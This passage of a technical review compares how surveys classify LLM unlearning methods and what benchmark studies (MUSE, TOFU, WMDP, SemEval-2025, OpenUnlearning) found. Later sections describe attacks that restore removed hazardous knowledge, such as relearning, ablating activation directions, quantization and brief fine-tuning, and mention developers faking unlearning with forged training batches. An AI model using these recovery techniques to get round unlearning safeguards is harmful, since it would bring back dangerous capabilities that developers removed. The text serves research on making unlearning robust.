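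**Inference-time methods** need much less computation to set up. People can read changes to the words of a prompt or answer, while changes to embeddings or logits are unreadable but usually more efficient. Qiu and colleagues warn that simple prompts and filters may fail against malicious users.

Some of these methods take a lot of computation to run. ALU (2025), for instance, uses four language-model agents for each query. One writes an answer, one produces several redacted versions, one scores them and one composes the final text. Qiu and colleagues praise its success and scalability, while Ren and colleagues point out that so many model calls make it slower than most methods of this kind.

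### Eight methods in four surveys

The table shows how four surveys classify the same eight methods. "Who's Harry Potter" is Eldan and Russinovich's method of replacing words from the books. Sparse-autoencoder clamping turns down internal features associated with the forgotten topic.

| Method | Liu and colleagues | Li, Geng and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
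| Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent | Direct fine-tuning: gradient ascent | Removal: gradient ascent | After training: loss on output |
| NPO | Variant of gradient ascent | Direct fine-tuning: preference optimization | Removal: variant of gradient ascent | After training: loss on output |
| Refusal training | Relabelling, a variant of gradient ascent | Direct fine-tuning: preference optimization | Suppression: refusal fine-tuning | After training: loss on output |
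| RMU | In the table of studies, but in no group | Localized modification: representation engineering | Suppression: activations | After training: loss on activations, with layers chosen by search |
| Task vectors | Mentioned under gradient ascent | Auxiliary models | Removal: model editing | After training: arithmetic on weights |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | Relabelling, a variant of gradient ascent | Direct fine-tuning: relabelling | Suppression: incorrect labels | After training: arithmetic on weights |
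| In-context unlearning | Input-based | Input/output-based | Suppression: input | At inference: input |
| Sparse-autoencoder clamping | Gap | Gap | Suppression: activations | After training: methods without a training loss |

The surveys agree on in-context unlearning but on little else. Their disagreement becomes a problem when someone rates or draws a conclusion about a whole group.

NPO is the clearest case. It is closely related to both gradient ascent and DPO, so either label is reasonable. A "Low" for utility is fair for gradient ascent as Li, Geng and colleagues define it, but it would be misleading for the gradient-ascent group in the other two surveys. That group includes NPO, which did far less damage on TOFU.

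The same problem affects the dispute over whether gradient ascent removes knowledge. Ren and colleagues say that gradient-ascent methods may only suppress it, but they include in that group NPO, methods that use second-order information and methods that target selected words. Li, Geng and colleagues rate gradient ascent "High" for robust forgetting, but they class NPO as preference optimization, which they rate "Medium". The two surveys disagree about gradient ascent itself, but they are much closer on NPO than their group names suggest.

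Refusal training can fall under two ratings even within one survey. Li, Geng and colleagues define relabelling as fine-tuning on generic or neutral replacement answers, which includes supervised training on "I don't know". They rate relabelling "Low" for utility, but they discuss refusals under preference optimization, which they rate "High". A reader could therefore defend either rating for Maini and colleagues' refusal training.

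Liu and colleagues also classify refusal training inconsistently. In their table, they describe one study of it as relabelling, but they later describe Maini and colleagues' refusals as positive examples for preference alignment.

One of the labels for "Who's Harry Potter" is misleading. Qiu and colleagues compare it to methods that train a "bad" model and subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model. Eldan and Russinovich did train a second model further on the books, but they used its predictions to find words specific to Harry Potter, then fine-tuned the original model on generic replacements. Relabelling describes that final step much better than weight arithmetic does.

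A later survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, does not settle these differences. It puts gradient ascent and selective retraining under data-centric methods because both aim to imitate training on a filtered dataset. Task vectors go under parameter-centric methods and prompts under hybrids. Gradient ascent changes the weights as directly as a task vector does, so this grouping again reflects a method's aim more than its mechanism. Anyone comparing ratings across surveys should look up each method by name rather than by group.

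The clamping row has gaps for different reasons. The technique was new when Liu and colleagues finished their December 2024 version. Li, Geng and colleagues cite a paper on unlearning with sparse autoencoders, which Li and Geng co-wrote, but they cite it in a passage on recovering suppressed answers. Ren and colleagues list the same paper as an unlearning method for vision-language models.

### Where clamping belongs

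Clamping is a good test of the stage grouping because it takes preparation after training but does its work at inference. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) describe the technique in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a list of features $z$, most of them inactive, and then reconstructs the activation as $\hat h$. Ren and colleagues give its training loss as

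$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \rho(z_i)$$

The left-hand term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes active features, so that each one tends to represent a pattern people can interpret, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Unlearning then takes three steps:

1. The developer finds features that are often active on forget-set text but not on retain-set text.
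2. When the model processes a prompt, the system sets those features to a negative number, $-C$.
3. The autoencoder turns the altered features back into an activation, which replaces the original one in the model.

Qiu and colleagues classify clamping as a method that acts after training, even though it doesn't change the model's weights and they describe it as happening "during inference".

Neither preparation nor changes to the weights can explain where the survey places clamping. The survey counts embedding corruption and offset unlearning as inference-time methods, although the first needs a trained classifier and the second needs a trained helper model. It also counts the method in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* as inference-time, although that method fine-tunes the model once to recognize special markers around the content to forget.

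This is probably because they define inference-time unlearning as a change to the input or output, which excludes changes in the middle of the network. Added modules are similarly hard to classify. The gated module that Ren, Dai and colleagues built adjusts how strongly it acts on each prompt, and some adapters use a detector to do much the same, but the survey lists both as methods that act after training.

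Adding a fourth category of inference-time methods, for those that change activations, would solve most of this. Clamping and modules that respond to the prompt would move there. *CodeUnlearn* (2024), which also uses a sparse autoencoder, could stay where it is because it includes a round of fine-tuning before the developer deletes the unwanted features.

The correction matters to anyone who plans to release a model, because people who download the weights can run the model without the autoencoder. A developer who sees clamping listed beside gradient ascent might assume that it changes the weights. The developer might also overlook the extra computation, since the autoencoder has to process activations for every query. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing suppression methods according to the part of the system they act on, with activations as one of the parts.

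## What experiments comparing the methods found

The surveys mostly compared methods that researchers had tested in separate experiments. A few studies have run many methods on the same model and data, and none found a method that was best at everything. When the target is hazardous knowledge, RMU does less damage than NPO to a model's ability to write and reason, but on the TOFU benchmark RMU reduces utility more than NPO does. The ranking of methods also depends heavily on how a study combines its scores. In one study, dropping one score moves gradient difference from last place to first.

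### MUSE: eight methods on news and novels

In July 2024, Lee and colleagues ran eight methods on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the news articles and ICLM for the Harry Potter books. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with a retain loss, and with a KL penalty. The other two methods were task vectors and a version of "Who's Harry Potter" that skips the relabelling step and instead subtracts a helper model's predictions as the model generates text. Gradient ascent and NPO shared one learning rate, so neither was tuned separately.

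| Method | News: copying | News: forgotten facts | News: leakage | News: kept facts | Books: forgotten facts | Books: kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
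| with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO both made the model unusable. Gradient ascent still got the best leakage score on the news articles, because an attacker can learn little by comparing the predictions of a model that predicts everything badly. Adding the retain loss restored some utility but made the forgotten articles look abnormally unlike training data. With the KL penalty, they still looked almost as much like training data as they had before unlearning.

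NPO's advantage over gradient ascent nearly disappeared on the news articles when both used the KL penalty. On the books, NPO preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep but removed slightly less of the targeted material. Task vectors barely changed either model, although Lee and colleagues describe them as especially effective at removing memorized content.

The stopping rule probably affected these results. Training was supposed to stop at the first epoch where the model's utility was below the retrained model's. In the tests on books, the original model was already below that level before unlearning began, so most runs would have stopped after one epoch. Longer training or a smaller learning rate might have changed the ranking of the methods.

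Lee and colleagues also enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. In a separate test, they split the larger set into four unlearning requests and applied them one after another. Utility fell in both tests.

### Nine methods with stricter tests of the answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, object that most studies judge a model's answers only by how many words they share with the correct ones. One unlearned model's answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then repeated "work" over and over, and still got a perfect overlap score. They therefore added measures of word variety, similarity in meaning and factual correctness.

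They tested seven existing combinations of losses and two of their own on TOFU, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. One of their own methods trains the model to find every next token equally likely on the forget set. Its loss for each token is

$$\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\big(K\,p(v)\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when every token has a probability of $1/K$, so it can't run away as gradient ascent does. Their other method adds a term to refusal training that keeps the real answer more likely than a refusal on retain-set questions.

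| Method | 10 authors: utility | 10 authors: forgetting | 20 authors: utility | 20 authors: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Refusals with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Refusals with new term | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

NPO easily beats gradient difference when a model has to forget 10 authors, but loses to it when the model has to forget 20. This is probably because a model trained with gradient difference loses utility early and then regains some, and five passes through the larger forget set give it more training steps to recover. When Yuan and colleagues trained for longer on the 10 authors, the model also regained some utility.

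The two new methods clearly did best, but the researchers who invented them ran the comparison. All the methods used the same learning rate and number of passes on TOFU, so the older ones might have done better with settings chosen for each.

Yuan and colleagues tuned the older methods when they made Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people, trying two training lengths and three learning rates. The ranking of the methods depended on the utility test. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, NPO with a retain loss reduced accuracy from 51% to zero, while gradient difference reduced it to 7%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 69% with NPO and to 27% with gradient difference.

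NPO also failed when requests to unlearn two authors at a time arrived one after another. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, and utility fell to nearly zero within a few rounds. Using the original model as the reference throughout largely solved this, but the developer must then store a model that still contains the data to be unlearned.

### SemEval-2025: a competition

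A competition lets each team tune its own method, which avoids handicapping a method with unsuitable settings. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The teams had to make OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters forget invented stories, invented people's personal details and real Wikipedia biographies. They submitted code, and the organizers ran it on forget and retain sets that the teams had never seen.

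The final score was the average of three numbers: a combined score for forgetting and retention, accuracy on MMLU, and a privacy score based on a membership inference attack. These are the results for the larger model:

| Team | Main approach | Final | Forgetting and retention | Privacy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | Gradient difference with adapters | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
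| ZJUKLAB | Merging two models unlearned with NPO and retain terms | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| YNU | Random answers, then alternating ascent and descent | 0.470 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | Adaptive RMU | 0.376 | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 |

ZJUKLAB scored higher than the winner on two of the three measures and would have won if the third, privacy, had not counted. Its privacy score of 0.048 means that the attack could distinguish forgotten biographies from unseen ones almost perfectly. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that attack scores and word overlap alone can't show whether unlearning succeeded.

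The organizers also had a utility rule, which excluded any system with MMLU accuracy below 0.371, or 75% of the original accuracy. The team SHA256 had a final score of 0.711, higher than the winner's, but was excluded because its MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275.

Plain gradient difference won, but the competition compared whole systems, not just losses. The winning team also chose its forget-set batches carefully and mixed in a much larger amount of retain data. Its model still produced garbage for some prompts. The organizers' baselines show how much settings matter, because the same learning rate and number of epochs made the larger model forget too much and the smaller one too little.

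### How one table gives three rankings

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of how the choice of metrics affects the ranking of methods. It introduces a shared software framework and uses it to compare eight methods on TOFU, with 20 authors to forget and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The eight include UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the score of the correct token, and AltPO, which trains it to prefer plausible false answers that it wrote itself.

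They scored forgetting, privacy and utility from 0 to 1. The privacy score measures how closely a model resembles a retrained one under four membership inference attacks. They took the harmonic mean of all three scores and, in an appendix, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility only. The last column is the ordinary average of all three scores.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy | Ordinary average |
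|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
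| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Gradient difference's tiny privacy score pulls its harmonic mean almost to zero. With and without that score, the mean is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.0033}+\frac{1}{0.79}} \approx 0.01, \qquad \frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.79}} \approx 0.87$$

Leaving out privacy therefore moves gradient difference from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. With the ordinary average, SimNPO is first again and gradient difference is second. All three rankings use the same models and answers.

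For deletion requests, the overall score without privacy is hard to defend, because six of the eight methods would beat the retrained model they are supposed to imitate. The retrained model can still guess some answers, so its forgetting score is only 0.31 and its harmonic mean without privacy would be 0.47. (Dorna and colleagues list 0.58, which matches the harmonic mean with privacy.)

The version that includes privacy also has problems. Dorna and colleagues tested the reliability of 12 measures on 60 models, half of which had learned the target facts, and on about 400 unlearned models that they then compressed or retrained. Three of the four membership attacks in the privacy score were the least reliable. The most reliable was extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest.

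They also chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer normally has no retrained model to measure privacy against. This favors settings that forget too much, which lowers a method's place in the final ranking. NPO might have ranked higher with gentler settings, so its large deficit to SimNPO can't be attributed to the loss functions alone. They planned 27 tuning runs per method, but the settings they list give 20 for gradient difference and refusal training, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for the rest.

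### NPO and RMU on hazardous knowledge

TOFU tests whether methods can remove facts a model learned in fine-tuning, whereas researchers designed RMU to remove knowledge learned in pretraining. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods on the biology part of WMDP with Llama 3 8B. They gave each method 125 training steps and searched over learning rates, retain weights and the main settings of each loss. Chongyu Fan and co-author Sijia Liu had helped develop SimNPO, one of the 12 methods.

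The two families had similar results on multiple-choice questions. NPO reduced WMDP accuracy to 28%, and RMU reduced it to 27%. The families differed when the researchers removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. A separate language model judged that the correct fact appeared in 70% of the original model's answers, 16% of RMU's, 2% of NPO's and none of SimNPO's.

Part of NPO's apparent advantage comes from broken output. When asked about a risk in RNA virus research, the NPO model wrote "@nate" repeatedly. RMU's response was also nonsense, but in ordinary words. RMU had the best average rank of the 12 methods across forgetting and utility, each measured with both kinds of question. SimNPO was the best of the methods related to gradient ascent.

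A second test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, makes the trade-off easier to see:

| Measure | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP, written answers (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| WMDP after training on mathematics (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
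| WMDP after training on film-review sentiment (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| WMDP after training on the forget set (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.79 |

MMLU accuracy is nearly the same, but the NPO model solves none of the mathematics problems. A developer who checked only multiple-choice scores would miss this failure.

Which family's forgetting lasts longer depends on how the model is trained afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated task restored much of the NPO model's accuracy but hardly any of the RMU model's. Training on the forget set itself restored more of the RMU model's accuracy than the NPO model's. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in the Llama tests when they compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions. Which method is riskier therefore depends on whether a developer expects harmless customization or a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

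NPO's better resistance to relearning may be another effect of damage to the model. Ataee and Triantafillou found that collapsed models relearned very little, and Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for NPO's resistance to hostile prompts. Training on the forget set also teaches the material again, so this relearning test can't separate recovered knowledge from new knowledge as well as Deeb and Roger's test did.

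The effect of storing the weights with less precision depended on the benchmark. On MUSE's books, 4-bit storage raised the NPO model's score on the facts it was meant to forget from 2.1 to 30.3. The RMU model's score on those facts fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on the facts it was meant to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. On WMDP, forgetting barely changed for either method.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) also found that RMU's advantage depended on the benchmark. After unlearning WMDP biology, RMU averaged 7.15 for readability on material the model was meant to retain, against 1.71 for NPO. On MUSE's books, NPO scored higher for readability (4.05 against 3.09), while RMU scored higher for specificity. RMU's 7.15 is higher than the original model's 5.53, so these scores are best treated as rough.

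NPO can also fail in the opposite way, leaving a model that writes fluently but still reveals what it was meant to forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes TOFU models that scored near zero on the usual measures but still gave the supposedly forgotten information in other words. According to the paper, when NPO lowers the probability of one wording, much of it moves to wordings with a similar meaning.

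### Making the forgetting last

Several defences try to keep forgotten knowledge from returning. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) makes forgetting hold for nearby settings of the weights as well as the current one:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the unlearning loss, which is low when forgetting succeeds, and $\delta$ is the weight change of size at most $\rho$ that does most to undo the forgetting. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that this change undoes little of it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses data from an unrelated task during unlearning, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to reverse it. Both this method and IRM can be added to NPO. TAR, which builds on RMU, simulates tampering during training to train the model to resist it.

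In Fan and colleagues' tests, all three generally improved resistance, including to kinds of change they weren't designed for, but TAR made written answers on other subjects markedly worse. Latent adversarial training, which adds hostile changes to RMU's activations during unlearning, brought no consistent improvement.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests defences with both families on Llama 3.1 8B. It uses Deeb and Roger's stricter method of retraining on some facts and testing on others. One defence, CIR, is meant to exclude representations irrelevant to the target from the unlearning update. The paper adds MCU, which concentrates on minor components, the directions in which activations vary least.

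With CIR alone, RMU's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity rose from 28.0% after unlearning to 50.5% after retraining. On biology, a combination of CIR, MCU and a third loss aimed at the MLP layers rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, with MMLU at 64.5%. The topics and losses differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to MCU, but 26.4% is close to guessing, and earlier methods failed the retraining test badly.

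### Unequal tuning

Many newer studies still tune their own method more than the methods they compare it with. *BLADE* (2026), for example, runs most older methods at OpenUnlearning's default settings but adjusts two of its own method's settings for each benchmark, so a win is weak evidence that its method is better. Using the same settings for every method doesn't solve the problem either. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which compares nine methods on models that process images and text, shared settings supported opposite conclusions about whether RMU or gradient ascent with a KL penalty was better.

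Tuning every method properly is expensive. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tunes each method for each benchmark with an automated search, but uses a cheaper substitute for the final test during the search, because one full evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the language model that graded the answers. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) attributes a substantial part of unlearning's practical cost to repeated tuning, and tries to replace much of that tuning by mixing the weights of models.

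Researchers can also reduce the influence of any one setting. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) tunes the methods until they forget roughly the same amount, then compares what they retain. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) runs each method with many settings and plots its Pareto frontier, the results that no other setting beats on both forgetting and retention. In one of its tests, each method gets nine runs. Plotting frontiers is the fairest design described here because readers can decide for themselves how to weigh forgetting against retention, although a frontier still depends on which measures of forgetting and utility are used.

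### The survey ratings under test

The comparisons cover three of the five kinds of method whose ratings by Geng and colleagues appear above:

| Kind of method | Rating | Evidence from the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Low utility | Confirmed without a retain loss; mixed with one |
| Gradient ascent | High robust forgetting | Some support for gradient difference against relearning, but damage to the model may explain it |
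| Preference optimization | High utility | Confirmed for NPO and SimNPO in OpenUnlearning; contradicted for NPO on MUSE and WMDP |
| Preference optimization | Medium robust forgetting | Plausible for NPO, which resists relearning somewhat better than RMU does but unrelated fine-tuning much worse |
| Representation engineering | High utility | Confirmed for RMU on WMDP; contradicted in OpenUnlearning, where RMU had the lowest utility |
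| Representation engineering | Medium robust forgetting | Plausible for RMU, which resists unrelated fine-tuning better than relearning |

The results also fit poorly with Ren and colleagues' grouping of methods by intention, which classes NPO as removal and RMU as suppression. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it was NPO's forgetting that unrelated fine-tuning undid.

The main comparisons leave out locate-then-unlearn methods such as WAGLE and MemFlex, so they can't test the "High" ratings for that approach. The SHA256 team did use a form of causal tracing to choose the first five layers to change, and its model forgot well but lost much of its general ability. This is one system, and the team had no control that changed other layers. The comparisons also leave out prompts and filters, so they don't test Liu and colleagues' claim that input-based methods may be less effective.

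The efficiency ratings are also largely untested, since none of these rankings includes computing time. A single run of gradient ascent may take little computation, but a developer who needs 20 runs to find a usable model uses about 20 times as much. The total could differ greatly between methods, since Boglioni and colleagues found SimNPO relatively easy to tune, while AlphaEdit needed extensive adjustment of its layers, edit size and data.

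## How long the surveys' conclusions lasted

The surveys' warnings have lasted much better than their ratings and favoured methods. Unlearning still tends to damage a model's other abilities, researchers still find it hard to define what a model should forget, and simple tests still miss knowledge that an attacker can recover. More specific advice often became outdated within months, and some of it conflicted with evidence that was already public.

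The table lists eight conclusions, each with a finding that confirms or undercuts it. A minus sign means the finding came out before the survey.

| Conclusion | Survey | Finding | Gap in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rounds of unlearning work better than one large one | Liu and colleagues, February 2024 | On MUSE, utility fell with successive requests, July 2024 | 5 | Weakened |
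| Tests should include attackers | Liu and colleagues, February 2024 | Łucki and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge, September 2024 | 7 | Confirmed |
| Localization is promising | Liu and colleagues, February 2024 | Lee, Hwang and colleagues did as well with random weights, May 2025 | 15 | Undercut |
| The scope of unlearning is often unclear | Liu and colleagues, February 2024 | *Unlearning in LLMs* still lists this as an open problem, January 2026 | 23 | Confirmed |
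| Gradient ascent rates "High" for robust forgetting | Geng and colleagues, May 2025 | Hu and colleagues brought forgotten content back, June 2024 | −11 | Undercut |
| Preference optimization rates "High" for utility | Geng and colleagues, May 2025 | NPO without a retain loss ruined models on MUSE, July 2024 | −10 | Undercut for NPO |
| Gradient ascent only suppresses knowledge | Ren and colleagues, June 2025 | Deeb and Roger tested for surviving facts, October 2024 | −8 | Confirmed for pretraining facts only |
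| Developers should look for the weights that hold the knowledge | Qiu and colleagues, October 2025 | Lee, Hwang and colleagues' test, May 2025 | −5 | Undercut |

These eight are a selection, so we can't calculate an average lifespan from them. Age can't explain the four rows with a minus sign, because the evidence was already available when each survey came out.

Geng and colleagues' "High" rating for gradient ascent is the clearest case. Liu and colleagues had already cited Hu and colleagues' relearning attack by December 2024. Geng and colleagues also cite the attack, but their rating doesn't reflect it.

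### Six versions of one survey

Liu and colleagues kept updating their survey for ten months, which makes it a good test of whether revision helps. They posted the first version on 13 February 2024 and replaced it on 15 February, 5 April, 2 July, 15 July and 6 December. The first version mentions neither the WMDP paper, which came out in March, nor the NPO paper, which came out in April. The sixth version uses both throughout, and its table has seven more rows, bringing the total to 22 studies. The file stayed the same size until April and had doubled by December, so they probably added most of the new material in July or later.

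| Subject | First version, February 2024 | Sixth version, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Sensitive to its settings | Can collapse, which NPO makes less likely |
| Successive requests | Better than one batch, but unresolved | Can harm general ability and undo earlier unlearning |
| Prompts and filters | Probably weaker than changing the model | Can match fine-tuning in tests, but still probably weaker |
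| Influence functions | Underestimated | Underestimated |
| Localization | Promising | Promising |
| Threats | Jailbreaks, extraction and later fine-tuning | Also relearning attacks, quantization and faked unlearning |
| Weighing forgetting against utility | Report both | Plot the best available trade-offs |

Liu and colleagues changed how they described unlearning for successive requests. In February, they cited Jang and colleagues and Chen and Yang as evidence that sequential unlearning outperforms batch unlearning, but added that repeated editing might harm a model. In December, they cited the same two papers when introducing sequential unlearning as a "complex challenge", and no longer described it as the better option.

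The sixth version adds a concern about faked unlearning. A developer might find other training batches that would have produced almost the same weights, then use them to claim that the model never depended on the deleted data. Liu and colleagues note that researchers are still studying whether such forgeries leave detectable errors.

The survey's recommendations changed much less between versions than its list of methods did. Both versions say localization has "possible dual advantages of efficiency and efficacy". Three months after *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the survey, Lee, Hwang and colleagues released experimental evidence against this claim.

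The conclusion about influence functions stayed the same, but the evidence for it changed. The first version relied mainly on a 2023 study that made influence functions practical for larger models. By December, the argument relied instead on Jia and colleagues' 2024 study of second-order training, which uses the curvature of the loss. The conclusion may be right, but because it stayed the same when the evidence changed, it looks more like a prior opinion than a result.

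Later evidence has also challenged the preference for second-order training. *Downgrade to Upgrade*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports that simpler optimizers often make forgetting more robust. Some of these optimizers keep only the sign of each number in the gradient. Others, called zeroth-order methods, compare the loss after small trial changes to the weights instead of computing a gradient. The paper's explanation is that their noisier updates lead the model to weights that later changes disturb less. Its experiments use the MUSE and WMDP benchmarks.

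Jia and colleagues measured how well a model forgets, so later work on how well the forgetting lasts doesn't prove them wrong. Still, a developer who cares about relearning would be unwise to choose a second-order method on the survey's advice alone.

### What the surveys say about each other

Researchers usually justify a new survey by calling the earlier ones incomplete or old. Liu and colleagues call theirs the first comprehensive, in-depth review and describe Si and colleagues' as preliminary. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) instead credit Blanco-Justicia and colleagues with the first comprehensive survey, although that survey's preprint appeared two months after Liu and colleagues' first version.

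The surveys' complaints that earlier surveys are out of date are more useful than their claims to be first. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier surveys appeared before July 2024 and either lack a systematic grouping or cover only one type of data. Qiu and colleagues later complained that earlier surveys missed work after October 2024. Both complaints are reasonable when applied to lists of methods. But even with wider coverage, Geng and colleagues still rated gradient ascent "High", and Qiu and colleagues still left out the localization test.

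### January 2026: familiar groups and a familiar mistake

Three surveys from 2026 give a better idea of what later writers kept. *Unlearning in LLMs*, by Lizzo and Heck, stays closest to the earlier surveys. It groups methods mainly by data, parameters and architecture. It has no table of low, medium and high ratings, and it discusses the WMDP benchmark but doesn't describe RMU.

Instead of rating methods, they plot each one's forget quality and utility on TOFU. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, the KL version and preference optimization fail the forgetting test at every forget set size. NPO passes, but its utility falls sharply as the forget set grows. This is hard to reconcile with the "High" rating that Geng and colleagues give preference optimization.

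The winner is UNLEARN, a method that Lizzo and Heck developed themselves. It finds directions in the weights that represent the topic to forget, then removes whatever they share with the directions for a topic to keep. For one direction of each kind, the calculation is

$$f' = f - \frac{f\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r$$

where $f$ is the direction to forget and $r$ is the one to keep. If $f$ is $(3, 4)$ and $r$ is $(1, 0)$, the shared part is $(3, 0)$, so the method removes only $(0, 4)$ from the model. In the plot, UNLEARN passes the forgetting test at every size and keeps almost all of the model's utility. That is an impressive result, but it comes from a comparison by the method's inventors, on a benchmark of invented facts.

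They also explain the test incorrectly, describing forget quality as a comparison with the original model instead of with one that was never trained on the forget set. Geng and colleagues had made the same mistake in February 2025, so the error lasted longer than many of the ratings.

### July 2026: how much access the attacker has

Shankar and colleagues concentrate on gradient-based methods and ask what each could withstand. They define three levels of forgetting:

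- **Behavioural suppression.** The model doesn't give the information in response to ordinary prompts.
- **Representation-level attenuation.** The information is weaker inside the model, but an attacker may recover some of it.
- **True forgetting.** The model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, both in its outputs and internally.

This adds a middle level to Ren and colleagues' division between removal and suppression. It also replaces the developer's intention with the result, which is a clear improvement. Shankar and colleagues then match the levels to different kinds of content:

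| Content | What the attacker can do | Level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | Send prompts | Behavioural suppression |
| Memorized personal data | Send prompts, knowing something about the model's design | Attenuation |
| Hazardous knowledge | Anything from sending prompts to reading the weights | True forgetting |
| Harmful responses to a planted trigger | Use the trigger | True forgetting |

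One review concludes that none of the methods it covers reaches true forgetting. It places 12 of the 13 gradient-based methods it compares at the lowest level and describes the other, Forgetting-MarI, as approaching attenuation. Forgetting-MarI tries to remove only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set, so that the model keeps facts that both sets support.

Shankar and colleagues rate plain gradient ascent "Low" and NPO "Moderate" for robustness against attackers. Geng and colleagues had ranked gradient ascent above preference optimization 14 months earlier. The new order is more plausible for a model that someone might use, but like the earlier one, it is a judgment drawn from different studies, so it could become outdated just as quickly.

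The evidence for the surveys' general pessimism is stronger. They cite Łucki and colleagues, who removed certain directions from an unlearned model's activations. The model then scored 64.7% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as 10 unrelated examples also restored most of its hazardous abilities.

The top level fits hazardous knowledge less well than the table suggests, because even a retrained model might piece the facts together from other sources. A developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge therefore needs to test whether the model still has the dangerous ability, as well as whether it resembles a retrained model.

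### September 2026: agents, memory and retrieval

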